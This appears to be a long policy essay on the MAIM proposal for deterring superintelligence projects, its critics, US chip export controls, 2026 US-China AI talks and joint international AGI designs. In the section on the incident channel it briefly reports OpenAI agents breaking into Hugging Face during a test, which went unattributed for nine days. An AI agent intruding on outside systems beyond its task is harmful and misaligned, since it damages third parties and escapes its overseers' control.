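Promises among American companies don't bind a developer in China, but a threat might have more effect. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state close to building superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that governments could use this danger as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

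### Why a leading project would be a target

Katzke and Futerman warn that a race to superintelligence could provoke an attack, because rivals would fear being overpowered. Hendrycks and his co-authors agree, and note that rivals would be in danger even if the leading country lost control of its system. But they think governments can deter one another by threatening to attack.

Rivals also have the means to sabotage a project, at least for now. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on AI.

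Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible responses as a ladder. A state starts by spying on the project, then covertly degrades its work, and then attacks it openly over computer networks. Physical attacks on data centres come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. On the last rung, the state threatens things unrelated to AI. The target can back down at any rung before the next attack.

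The paper says MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. Its authors say they are not advocating attacks. They want governments to make the standoff more stable, and together with the later essay by Hendrycks and Khoja they propose five main ways to do it:

- Explain the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
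- Develop cyberattacks that can disable an AI project, so that missiles aren't the only option.
- Build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people.
- Learn to tell dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers, with inspections if possible.
- Avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

Keeping laboratories vulnerable to sabotage conflicts with much of the advice for a national project. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want the government to protect American laboratories against the best spies in the world, which would also protect them against sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this could be dangerous, because if better security makes cyberattacks and covert sabotage fail, a rival can only threaten missile strikes, and so must choose between a major act of war and doing nothing.

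### Why the authors reject a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues think the Manhattan Project that the US-China Commission recommended would provoke the attack they describe. They picture a desert compound that satellites could easily spot, whose staff would have to include many Chinese nationals because so many of the best researchers are Chinese. The plan also depends on China accepting permanent inferiority, or the risk that an American system would escape control and kill everyone, without trying to prevent either.

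*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States pursue two other policies alongside deterrence. One is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. Deterrence does little to stop terrorists, who may have no data centres to threaten. Under the proposal, governments would treat advanced chips somewhat like the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction, tracking their location, licensing exports and stopping smugglers. Developers would guard their model weights against theft, train models to refuse dangerous requests and check who their customers are.

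*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that the United States become more competitive by making more AI chips at home in case China attacks Taiwan, securing its supply of drones, bringing AI into its armed forces, attracting foreign scientists and writing laws for AI agents. The aim is for the country to be strong without seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. But the chips and electricity that strengthen an economy can also be used to train a superintelligence, so a rival would find it hard to tell whether the United States was trying to build one or only to strengthen its economy.

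### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | AI deterrence (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The attacker's cities and armed forces | The rival's AI project, and other targets if that fails |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radar can detect missiles within minutes | Progress is gradual and happens inside companies |
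| Whether the threatened side can still retaliate | Yes, with submarines and hidden missiles | Yes, because sabotage leaves its other forces intact |
| Whether a state must know who attacked it | Yes | No, according to the authors |
| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify an agreement |

The second and fourth rows show the main source of instability. A country that sabotages an AI project has to expect retaliation, perhaps from a nuclear power, but if it waits too long, it may face a superintelligence that can disarm it and leave it unable to retaliate. Under MAD, neither side gained by striking first, because the victim could always strike back. Mazarr therefore says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, since it requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

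Mazarr, who works at RAND, had already criticised the proposal with two colleagues a few days after it appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also argued that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. If so, the threat of sabotage gives a country close to superintelligence a reason to hurry.

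Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear parallel was mainly a way to explain the idea, and that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. They instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that the risk of losing its project is enough to deter a state, even if the state doesn't know who might sabotage the project.

The Iranian case shows that states attack programmes they fear, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. The point about attribution is also only partly right, because engineers who think an ordinary bug caused a failed training run learn nothing about how determined a rival is, and they start the run again.

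### When an attack would look worthwhile

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a government would have to weigh. Suppose China believes there is a chance p that an American project will produce a decisive superintelligence unless somebody stops it, and counts this as a loss of 100. An attack has a chance s of stopping the project. It also has an expected cost C, which includes retaliation and the risk of a wider war. China pays C even if the project would have come to nothing. An attack is better than doing nothing if

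p × s × 100 > C.

| Response | Chance of stopping the project, s | Cost, C | Better than nothing if p is above | Best response if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 3 | 10% | 10–35% |
| Open cyberattack | 50% | 10 | 20% | 35–75% |
| Missile strike | 90% | 40 | 44% | above 75% |

If p is 50%, for example, covert sabotage has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 − 3 = 12. The expected gain is 15 for an open cyberattack and 5 for a missile strike, so China does best with the cyberattack. As its estimate of American progress rises, China chooses more escalatory attacks.

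The harm from escalation matters just as much. Suppose Chinese leaders decide that a missile strike would probably lead to nuclear war, and the harm rises from 40 to 90. They would then gain nothing from a strike, even if they were certain the project would succeed. American leaders who know this can ignore the threat of missiles but still have to worry about cyberattacks.

China could also wait for better information. Suppose p is 50% and another month of spying would show for certain whether the project is dangerous. China could then launch missiles if it is, for a gain of 90 − 40 = 50, and do nothing if it isn't. Waiting has an expected gain of 0.5 × 50 = 25, which is better than the 15 from a cyberattack today. However, if a dangerous project has more than a 40% chance of succeeding during that month, the expected gain from waiting falls below 15 and China should attack now, even though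 there is a 50% chance that the project is no threat.

Fast progress therefore creates pressure to attack on weak evidence. The United States can reason the same way and may decide to hit China's cyber forces first. Researchers disagree about how strong this pressure would be in practice. In another RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the factors that would push states towards an attack, and they consider an attack much less likely than Hendrycks and his co-authors do.

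### Whether rivals could see the danger coming

The example assumes that China can estimate p, which many critics doubt. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. Three concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Two more require the rivals to be able and willing to carry out their threat. The last two require the threatened loss to exceed what the state would gain, and the prospect of losses and gains to affect what the state does.

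Abecassis thinks the red line is the biggest weakness. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help. Developers can approach that point gradually by giving AI a little more of the work each month, and no single month would clearly justify an attack. They could also approach it without aiming for it, since a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. A model can even become more capable after training, when engineers give it new tools.

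The evidence from Anthropic supports this objection. Even with the company's cooperation, METR's staff could not measure precisely how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A foreign spy agency would have to make a harder judgement with much worse access, and lives might depend on it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways American spies could misjudge China's AI progress. They might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was only planning a national cloud service. Or they might miss a better algorithm, which can't be seen from space as a data centre can, and fail to act at all. DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1 model surprised senior American officials in this way.

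Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, often at several sites, and that governments might spread false information to make their progress look slower than it is. Spying could also make the race worse. An agent who gets close enough to judge a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the rival can't tell whether the agent is there to monitor the project or to copy it.

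Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies. MIRI's paper calls this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line unless it can detect the crossing, and it needs the inspections to do that. It could threaten other targets until the rival accepted inspections, but governments have good reasons to resist blackmail.

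Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no enemy has taken down the American power grid. Governments could start with a vague line and make it clearer through regular talks. If the talks failed, a small act of sabotage would serve as a warning. They also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

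A vague red line can work when both sides will at least agree afterwards on what happened. Everyone would notice if a power grid failed, but the two sides might not agree on what an AI project had done, so the grid is a poor comparison. A country that believed it was doing ordinary product development would see a "warning" as an unprovoked attack.

### Whether sabotage would work

Even a government that correctly identified a dangerous project might not be able to stop it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to an earlier one if somebody damages the latest. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued developing AI, but more slowly, though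 he admits that the sample is small.

An attack is less useful if it only delays a project. Suppose the Americans would probably rebuild after a missile strike, so the strike has a 30% chance of preventing the loss instead of 90%. Its expected benefit is then at most 30, while the harm to China from launching it is still 40, so China should never launch one. To deter the Americans, it would have to threaten something more valuable than data centres. Abecassis calls this a move from denial, which makes the project fail, to punishment, which makes the other side regret having tried. Punishment is much more likely than denial to end in war.

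Critics at RAND doubt the threat for a similar reason. Mazarr says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In an earlier commentary, he, Rehman and Mueller also point out that a state whose project is sabotaged loses roughly what it would have lost by giving it up, so a state might as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might try, but think the threat would still help. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods if rivals said they would attack only the riskiest ones. If it refused inspections and kept building up its defences after several warnings, its rivals would know its intentions and could plan accordingly. Hendrycks and Khoja call these plans "sober next steps" but don't say what they would be. A rival that had already tried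 sabotage would have to either give in or risk a much larger conflict.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage, given that they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough, because a country that fully automated its research might leap ahead before the other caught up. This is the familiar dispute over how fast AI could improve itself, which deterrence theory can't settle.

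### Whether the doctrine itself adds to the danger

Mazarr expects MAIM to produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories for signs that it must attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger comes from superintelligence itself, and that MAIM is meant to reduce it. They argue that if superintelligence threatens states' survival, states will consider attacking with or without a doctrine, and clear rules would at least make an attack by mistake less likely. They accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

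Governments would have a motive to attack a rival's project even if the paper had never been written. But they would still have to act on that motive, and the doctrine would make an attack easier to order by having them build the weapons, choose the targets and tell the public that sabotage is self-defence. These preparations would be worthwhile if leaders would otherwise improvise in a panic, but harmful if they would otherwise never have seriously considered an attack.

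Some of the critics propose the opposite policy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, spread out and protect their own so that an attack would fail. He would also strengthen power grids, computer networks and other systems against AI-enabled attacks, and keep investing so that America doesn't fall far behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to make the country resilient enough to withstand a rival's success.

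This disagreement is largely about how fast AI will advance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in thousands of small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. In that case protection is reassuring, because no country gains much by striking first. But if AI could leap ahead within months, a country that hid and fortified its data centres would seem to be preparing for that leap. A government that doesn't know which view is right can still protect its power grid and hospitals without threatening anyone.

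### Whether any government has taken up the idea

In its April 2025 critique, MIRI asked why states were not yet visibly using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, beyond export controls. Mazarr later wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government "seems to be thinking this way". He says that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as inventing it.

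American policy in 2026 fits his description. The Genesis Mission, the June order and the plans for the Super Intelligence Force contain no public threat against foreign AI projects. The Pentagon's stated aim of decisive military superiority is closer to the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Governments don't announce covert sabotage, so its absence from the public record doesn't prove that there has been none. But a secret policy can't do much to deter rivals, because they don't know about the threat. The public record is therefore evidence against the claim that MAIM already describes how the leading powers behave, and weaker evidence against the prediction that they will behave this way once superintelligence seems close. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate for IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims, the first of which is that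 China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. Without that expectation, Chinese leaders have little reason to attack.

### Whether threats make agreements easier

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". States rarely accept inspections without a strong reason, and the fear of sabotage could provide one. An agreement to limit AI also needs some way to deal with cheats, and a state has less to gain from cheating if it knows its project is vulnerable to sabotage.

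The same threat can discourage openness. A government that shows inspectors where its largest data centres are and how they work also gives a potential attacker a list of targets. It will be more willing to do this if it believes that only a clear violation would lead to an attack, but MAIM's vague red lines make that hard to believe. MIRI adds that states would have to check information obtained by threats very carefully before trusting it.

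Abecassis would keep the threat but move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily than automated research, and there would be more time to respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed something similar in 2023: an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits and require both countries to give up far more than *Superintelligence Strategy* does. Neither country is likely to accept it merely because the other has threatened to attack.

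## Rivalry and coordination between the United States and China

The United States tries to stay ahead of China in AI mainly by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can use, rather than by publicly threatening to sabotage Chinese AI projects. In 2026 it also opened talks with Beijing about the dangers of AI. How much either side could safely agree to depends on the size of the American lead and on what China is trying to build.

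### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead run from a few months to many years. Amodei says it is rarely more than six to twelve months. In September 2026 Trump claimed a lead of a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, the big American cloud companies invested about nine times as much in 2025 as their Chinese counterparts. Bank of America's higher estimate of Chinese investment lowers the ratio to about 3.6.

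These estimates measure different things, and a large gap in spending can mean a modest gap in time. Suppose the computing power behind the best models quadruples every year, and each country's computing power is proportional to its investment. A country that invests a ninth as much as the leader is then about 19 months behind, because that is how long computing power takes to grow ninefold. If the leader invests 3.6 times as much, the gap is about 11 months.

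The gap between models may be smaller still, because a follower doesn't have to discover everything for itself. Chinese developers can read published research, rent American chips abroad and train their models on American models' answers. They may also steal American technology. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Chipmaking is much harder to copy, because it depends on machines that take years to develop and that the United States and its allies restrict.

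The people who give these estimates also have reasons to favour them. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, Bessent's department helped write the latest ones, and Trump wants credit for being ahead. Comparisons of public models miss some of the best systems, which companies keep to themselves. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, so public models may understate what American developers can already build. Outsiders know even less about unreleased Chinese models.

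### Whether China is racing to AGI

China's published plans emphasise using AI widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and sets no date for AGI. This fits the strategy Luong describes in *Two Loops*. Roytburg (2026) adds in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. A government that expected its models to confer military dominance would probably want to keep them secret.

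Chip purchases also suggest that China expects a long competition. If its leaders thought the first country to build AGI would dominate the world, and that this could happen within two or three years, they would presumably want every good chip they could get. American law lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build their own chips and the technology around them. Giving up computing power now to become self-sufficient later makes sense if a country expects the competition to last. However, this is one American official's account, and buyers may also have feared that Washington would withdraw the licences, or have found better chips to rent abroad.

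However, two Beijing institutes openly aim at AGI, and several Chinese companies build models close to the frontier. The Chinese military also wants AI for reasons that have little to do with factories. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. This programme is serious, but it requires fast, reliable systems more than superintelligence.

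On balance, wide use of AI looks like the Chinese leadership's priority for now. This doesn't show how China would behave if AGI seemed close. The factories, engineers and power stations that support wide use would also support a race to AGI. Luong leaves open the possibility that a chip shortage forced this strategy on China. If so, Beijing might start racing once it could make enough chips.

### How the chip controls work

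A country with fewer advanced chips can train fewer large models and test fewer ideas. The United States has tried to limit China's supply by requiring licences for chip exports. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to ship to about 40 countries, or to ship anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

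A Chinese company could get around these rules by renting chips that a Malaysian firm had bought and installed in Malaysia, and using them over the internet. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

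On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting large rentals of this kind. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. This measure is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives.

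A cluster of 750 H100s is small by current standards, and a Chinese developer couldn't train a frontier model on it. Running for 100 days at 40% of its theoretical speed, it could do about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, around a quarter of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

The rest of the rule is meant to stop companies from hiding what they rent:

- Sites that share computing work count as one data centre.
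- Suppliers have to find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to say, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- Chips already abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence.
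- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because Commerce thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report on their chips each month.

The rule still has gaps. A company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of twenty unconnected sites. Training one large model across them would be hard, but the company could use all 14,000 chips to serve customers. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for social media users, and a company might use this as cover for other work. Commerce will decide licence applications case by case, so a future administration could allow much more.

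A court could also object, because Commerce had previously told companies that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the department thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale also points to a split within the government, since Commerce announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

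### Whether the controls buy time

Trump himself has made the main argument against strict controls. "China makes chips too," he told reporters on 20 November, adding that if America didn't sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia turn to Chinese chipmakers, which can spend the income on developing better chips. Supporters of the controls reply that a chip industry takes many years to build, and that the most important period for AI may fall within those years.

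An example with invented numbers shows how both could be right. Suppose that without controls China has 60 units of computing power, growing by 25% a year. With controls it has only 20 units, but the extra business for Chinese chipmakers raises growth to 60% a year.

| Years from now | China's computing power without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 94 | 51 |
| 4 | 147 | 131 |
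| 6 | 229 | 336 |

If transformative AI arrives in two years, US export controls will have left China with about half the computing power it would otherwise have had, but if it arrives in six, China will have almost 50% more than it would have had without them. Someone who expects transformative AI soon therefore has good reason to support controls that someone who expects it later would consider self-defeating.

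The example depends on American sales slowing Chinese chipmakers down. But the weak demand for H200s suggests that China is building its own industry even when it can buy American chips. If so, selling more would give Chinese developers extra computing power but do little to keep them dependent on the United States. On the available evidence, the case for export controls over the next few years is stronger than the case against them.

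Controls also affect the rest of the relationship. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An obvious one is to restrict exports of minerals that chipmakers need, since China dominates the supply of several of them. China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end in late November. The race models also suggest that if controls make China more hostile, part of the safety benefit of a longer lead disappears.

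### How the talks began

President Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, made the first presidential agreement on military AI in November 2024, before Trump returned to office. They affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The official Chinese summary repeated the point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, so both governments had put it in writing.

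Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the visit brought AI into a more practical strategic dialogue. Zongyuan Zoe Liu was more sceptical in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* (2026). She compared the two official accounts and found that the Americans were advertising deals while the Chinese were advertising a doctrine, and that the two sides meant different things by the phrase they shared.

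The AI talks took shape in September, when Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on the 20th and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Chip controls stayed off the agenda, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out made it easier to start talking, but it also meant that the Americans weren't offering the concession China most wanted.

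Xi reached Washington three days later. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and Xi told him that AI should stay "always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

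The White House and China's State Council issued closely matching announcements, and the most visible difference is the dialogue's name. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue". The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept the old one. The difference is minor, but it shows that a leader's claim about what the other side accepted can differ from that side's own text.

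### What the incident channel could do

Bessent explained the aims in a speech on 10 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The channel would let each side warn the other quickly of serious incidents and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said nobody should have illusions about how much the two countries differ.

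Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese electricity company instead. Chinese engineers would have seen a skilled intrusion from American computers and might have concluded that the American government was preparing an attack. An American official could have used the channel to tell China that a test had gone wrong, name the company responsible and explain how to block the agents. This could have prevented China from retaliating for an intrusion that nobody had ordered.

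But the official would first have to know who was responsible. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the July attack to discover that its own agents were probably responsible, and it would then have had to tell the government. Until it did, American officials using the channel would have had nothing to report, or might have sincerely denied that any American was involved.

China would also have to believe the explanation. A government that had ordered a real cyberattack could use the same story as an excuse. The channel would therefore work much better if the two countries agreed in advance what evidence to send with a warning, such as logs of the agents' actions.

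Neither government has published that kind of detail. In September, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Two months later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

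United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September dialogue and that officials scheduled the next round for 27 November. By early December, neither government seemed to have announced any results from that round.

### The Shenzhen understandings

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting. At the meeting, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control.

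The following day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not regulations that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. These remarks don't strictly contradict his speech, since he could reject rules that cover every country and still accept a deal with China alone. But he also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", and gave no details of the guardrails or when the two sides would negotiate them.

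Bessent announced the most definite result in a television interview that day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. This goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA points out that, unlike that statement, it does not appear in any written account of the meeting.

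| Subject at Shenzhen | What American officials said | What Chinese accounts say |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Humans always involved, and no major operation without one | AI should remain under human control, with no specific limit on weapons |
| Rules | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Closer communication and coordination on safety, with no specific mechanism |
| Competition | The United States must stay ahead | The two sides should manage their disagreements |

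The Chinese entries come from Global Times; Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report that examines the foreign ministry's account; and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They neither contradict nor confirm Bessent. China could later say it had agreed only to a general principle, and no published text would prove it wrong.

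Even if both sides accept Bessent's version, they could interpret it very differently. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If an AI system proposes 200 targets and an officer has ten minutes to approve them, the officer has three seconds for each. A human is then "involved" but can do little more than trust the machine. Liao fears that wartime commanders will come to rely on AI recommendations in this way unless the two countries define which decisions people must make.

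### Which commitments mean something

| Commitment | How specific it is | Whether the other side can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Named leaders and a date for the second round | Yes, since each side knows whether the other turns up |
| Incident channel | Agreed in principle, with no public list of incidents | Partly, since a country may notice incidents that reach its own networks |
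| Exchange of testing practices | An American expectation | Partly, since each side sees what it receives but not what the other withholds |
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | One clear decision, in both governments' written accounts | Hardly, since command systems are secret |
| Humans in major military operations | "Major" and "involved" have no public definition | Hardly, for the same reason |
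| "Joint guardrails" | No published content | No |

The commitments that are easiest to check require the least of either country. The military understanding requires more, but it is harder to check because software that recommends a strike can look the same from outside as software that orders one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A promise like this can still have some effect, because it gives officers and engineers on each side a reason to object to a fully automatic system.

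Neither country has publicly accepted any limit on developing AI, and these agreements don't restrict how large a model either may train, how much computing power it may use or how far it may let AI automate AI research. The only binding limit is the chip rule that the United States imposed on China. Bessent said that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories must stay at the frontier as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

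The agreements do little to resolve a trust dilemma between the two countries. Neither has promised to hold back on AI development, so even perfect compliance would not show whether either country would do so. The agreements could still prevent an accidental war, and they give officials on both sides practice at sharing sensitive information, which any later agreement on AI development would need.

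Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the dialogue turn next to a more demanding topic, what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required the same tests for hacking ability and told each other which models had passed, each could run the tests on the other's public models to check the results. These checks wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but they wouldn't require either country to open its laboratories to inspectors.

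The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Miami, where officials expect him to hold his fourth meeting of the year with Xi. The wider summit is unlikely to produce rules for AI. The American government has made reducing regulation one of its priorities for the G20 (Martí Noticias, *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*), and by July it saw the summit as a backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting (Patrick 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*).

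The two leaders will also have to divide their time between AI, the chip dispute, and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If they want to show progress on AI, the easiest steps would be to publish a list of incidents that each side must report, name the offices that will respond to messages on the channel, and put the military understanding in writing in both languages.

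## A joint international project

No agreement between the United States and China so far limits how fast either may develop AI. A joint project would go much further, because several states would fund and control advanced AI together and share what it produced. If every state able to build AGI joined and gave up its own attempt, none would have to fear that another would build it first. A project with fewer members would end the race among them but not with outsiders, so how it treats those outsiders matters a lot.

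### Four designs

CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share machines that few of them could afford alone. Chatham House, a London think tank, says this record of pooling money and expertise has led some people to suggest a similar institution for AI safety. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European version in which member countries would have ultimate control, advised by two independent expert boards.

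Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made a far more drastic proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe, and stop if it couldn't. *Taking control* (2023) includes the same institution in a wider plan to reduce the risk of extinction.

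Everyone outside the project would have to keep training runs below 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed. A cluster of 750 H100 chips, the size that triggers November's American export rule, could reach that limit in about 20 days. Governments would therefore have to monitor many fairly small data centres, and the number would grow over time because the limit would fall as algorithms improved.

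Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its proposal on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found the project, hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work, and ban other frontier training in their own countries. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave AGI to private companies but let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them.

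| | European CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
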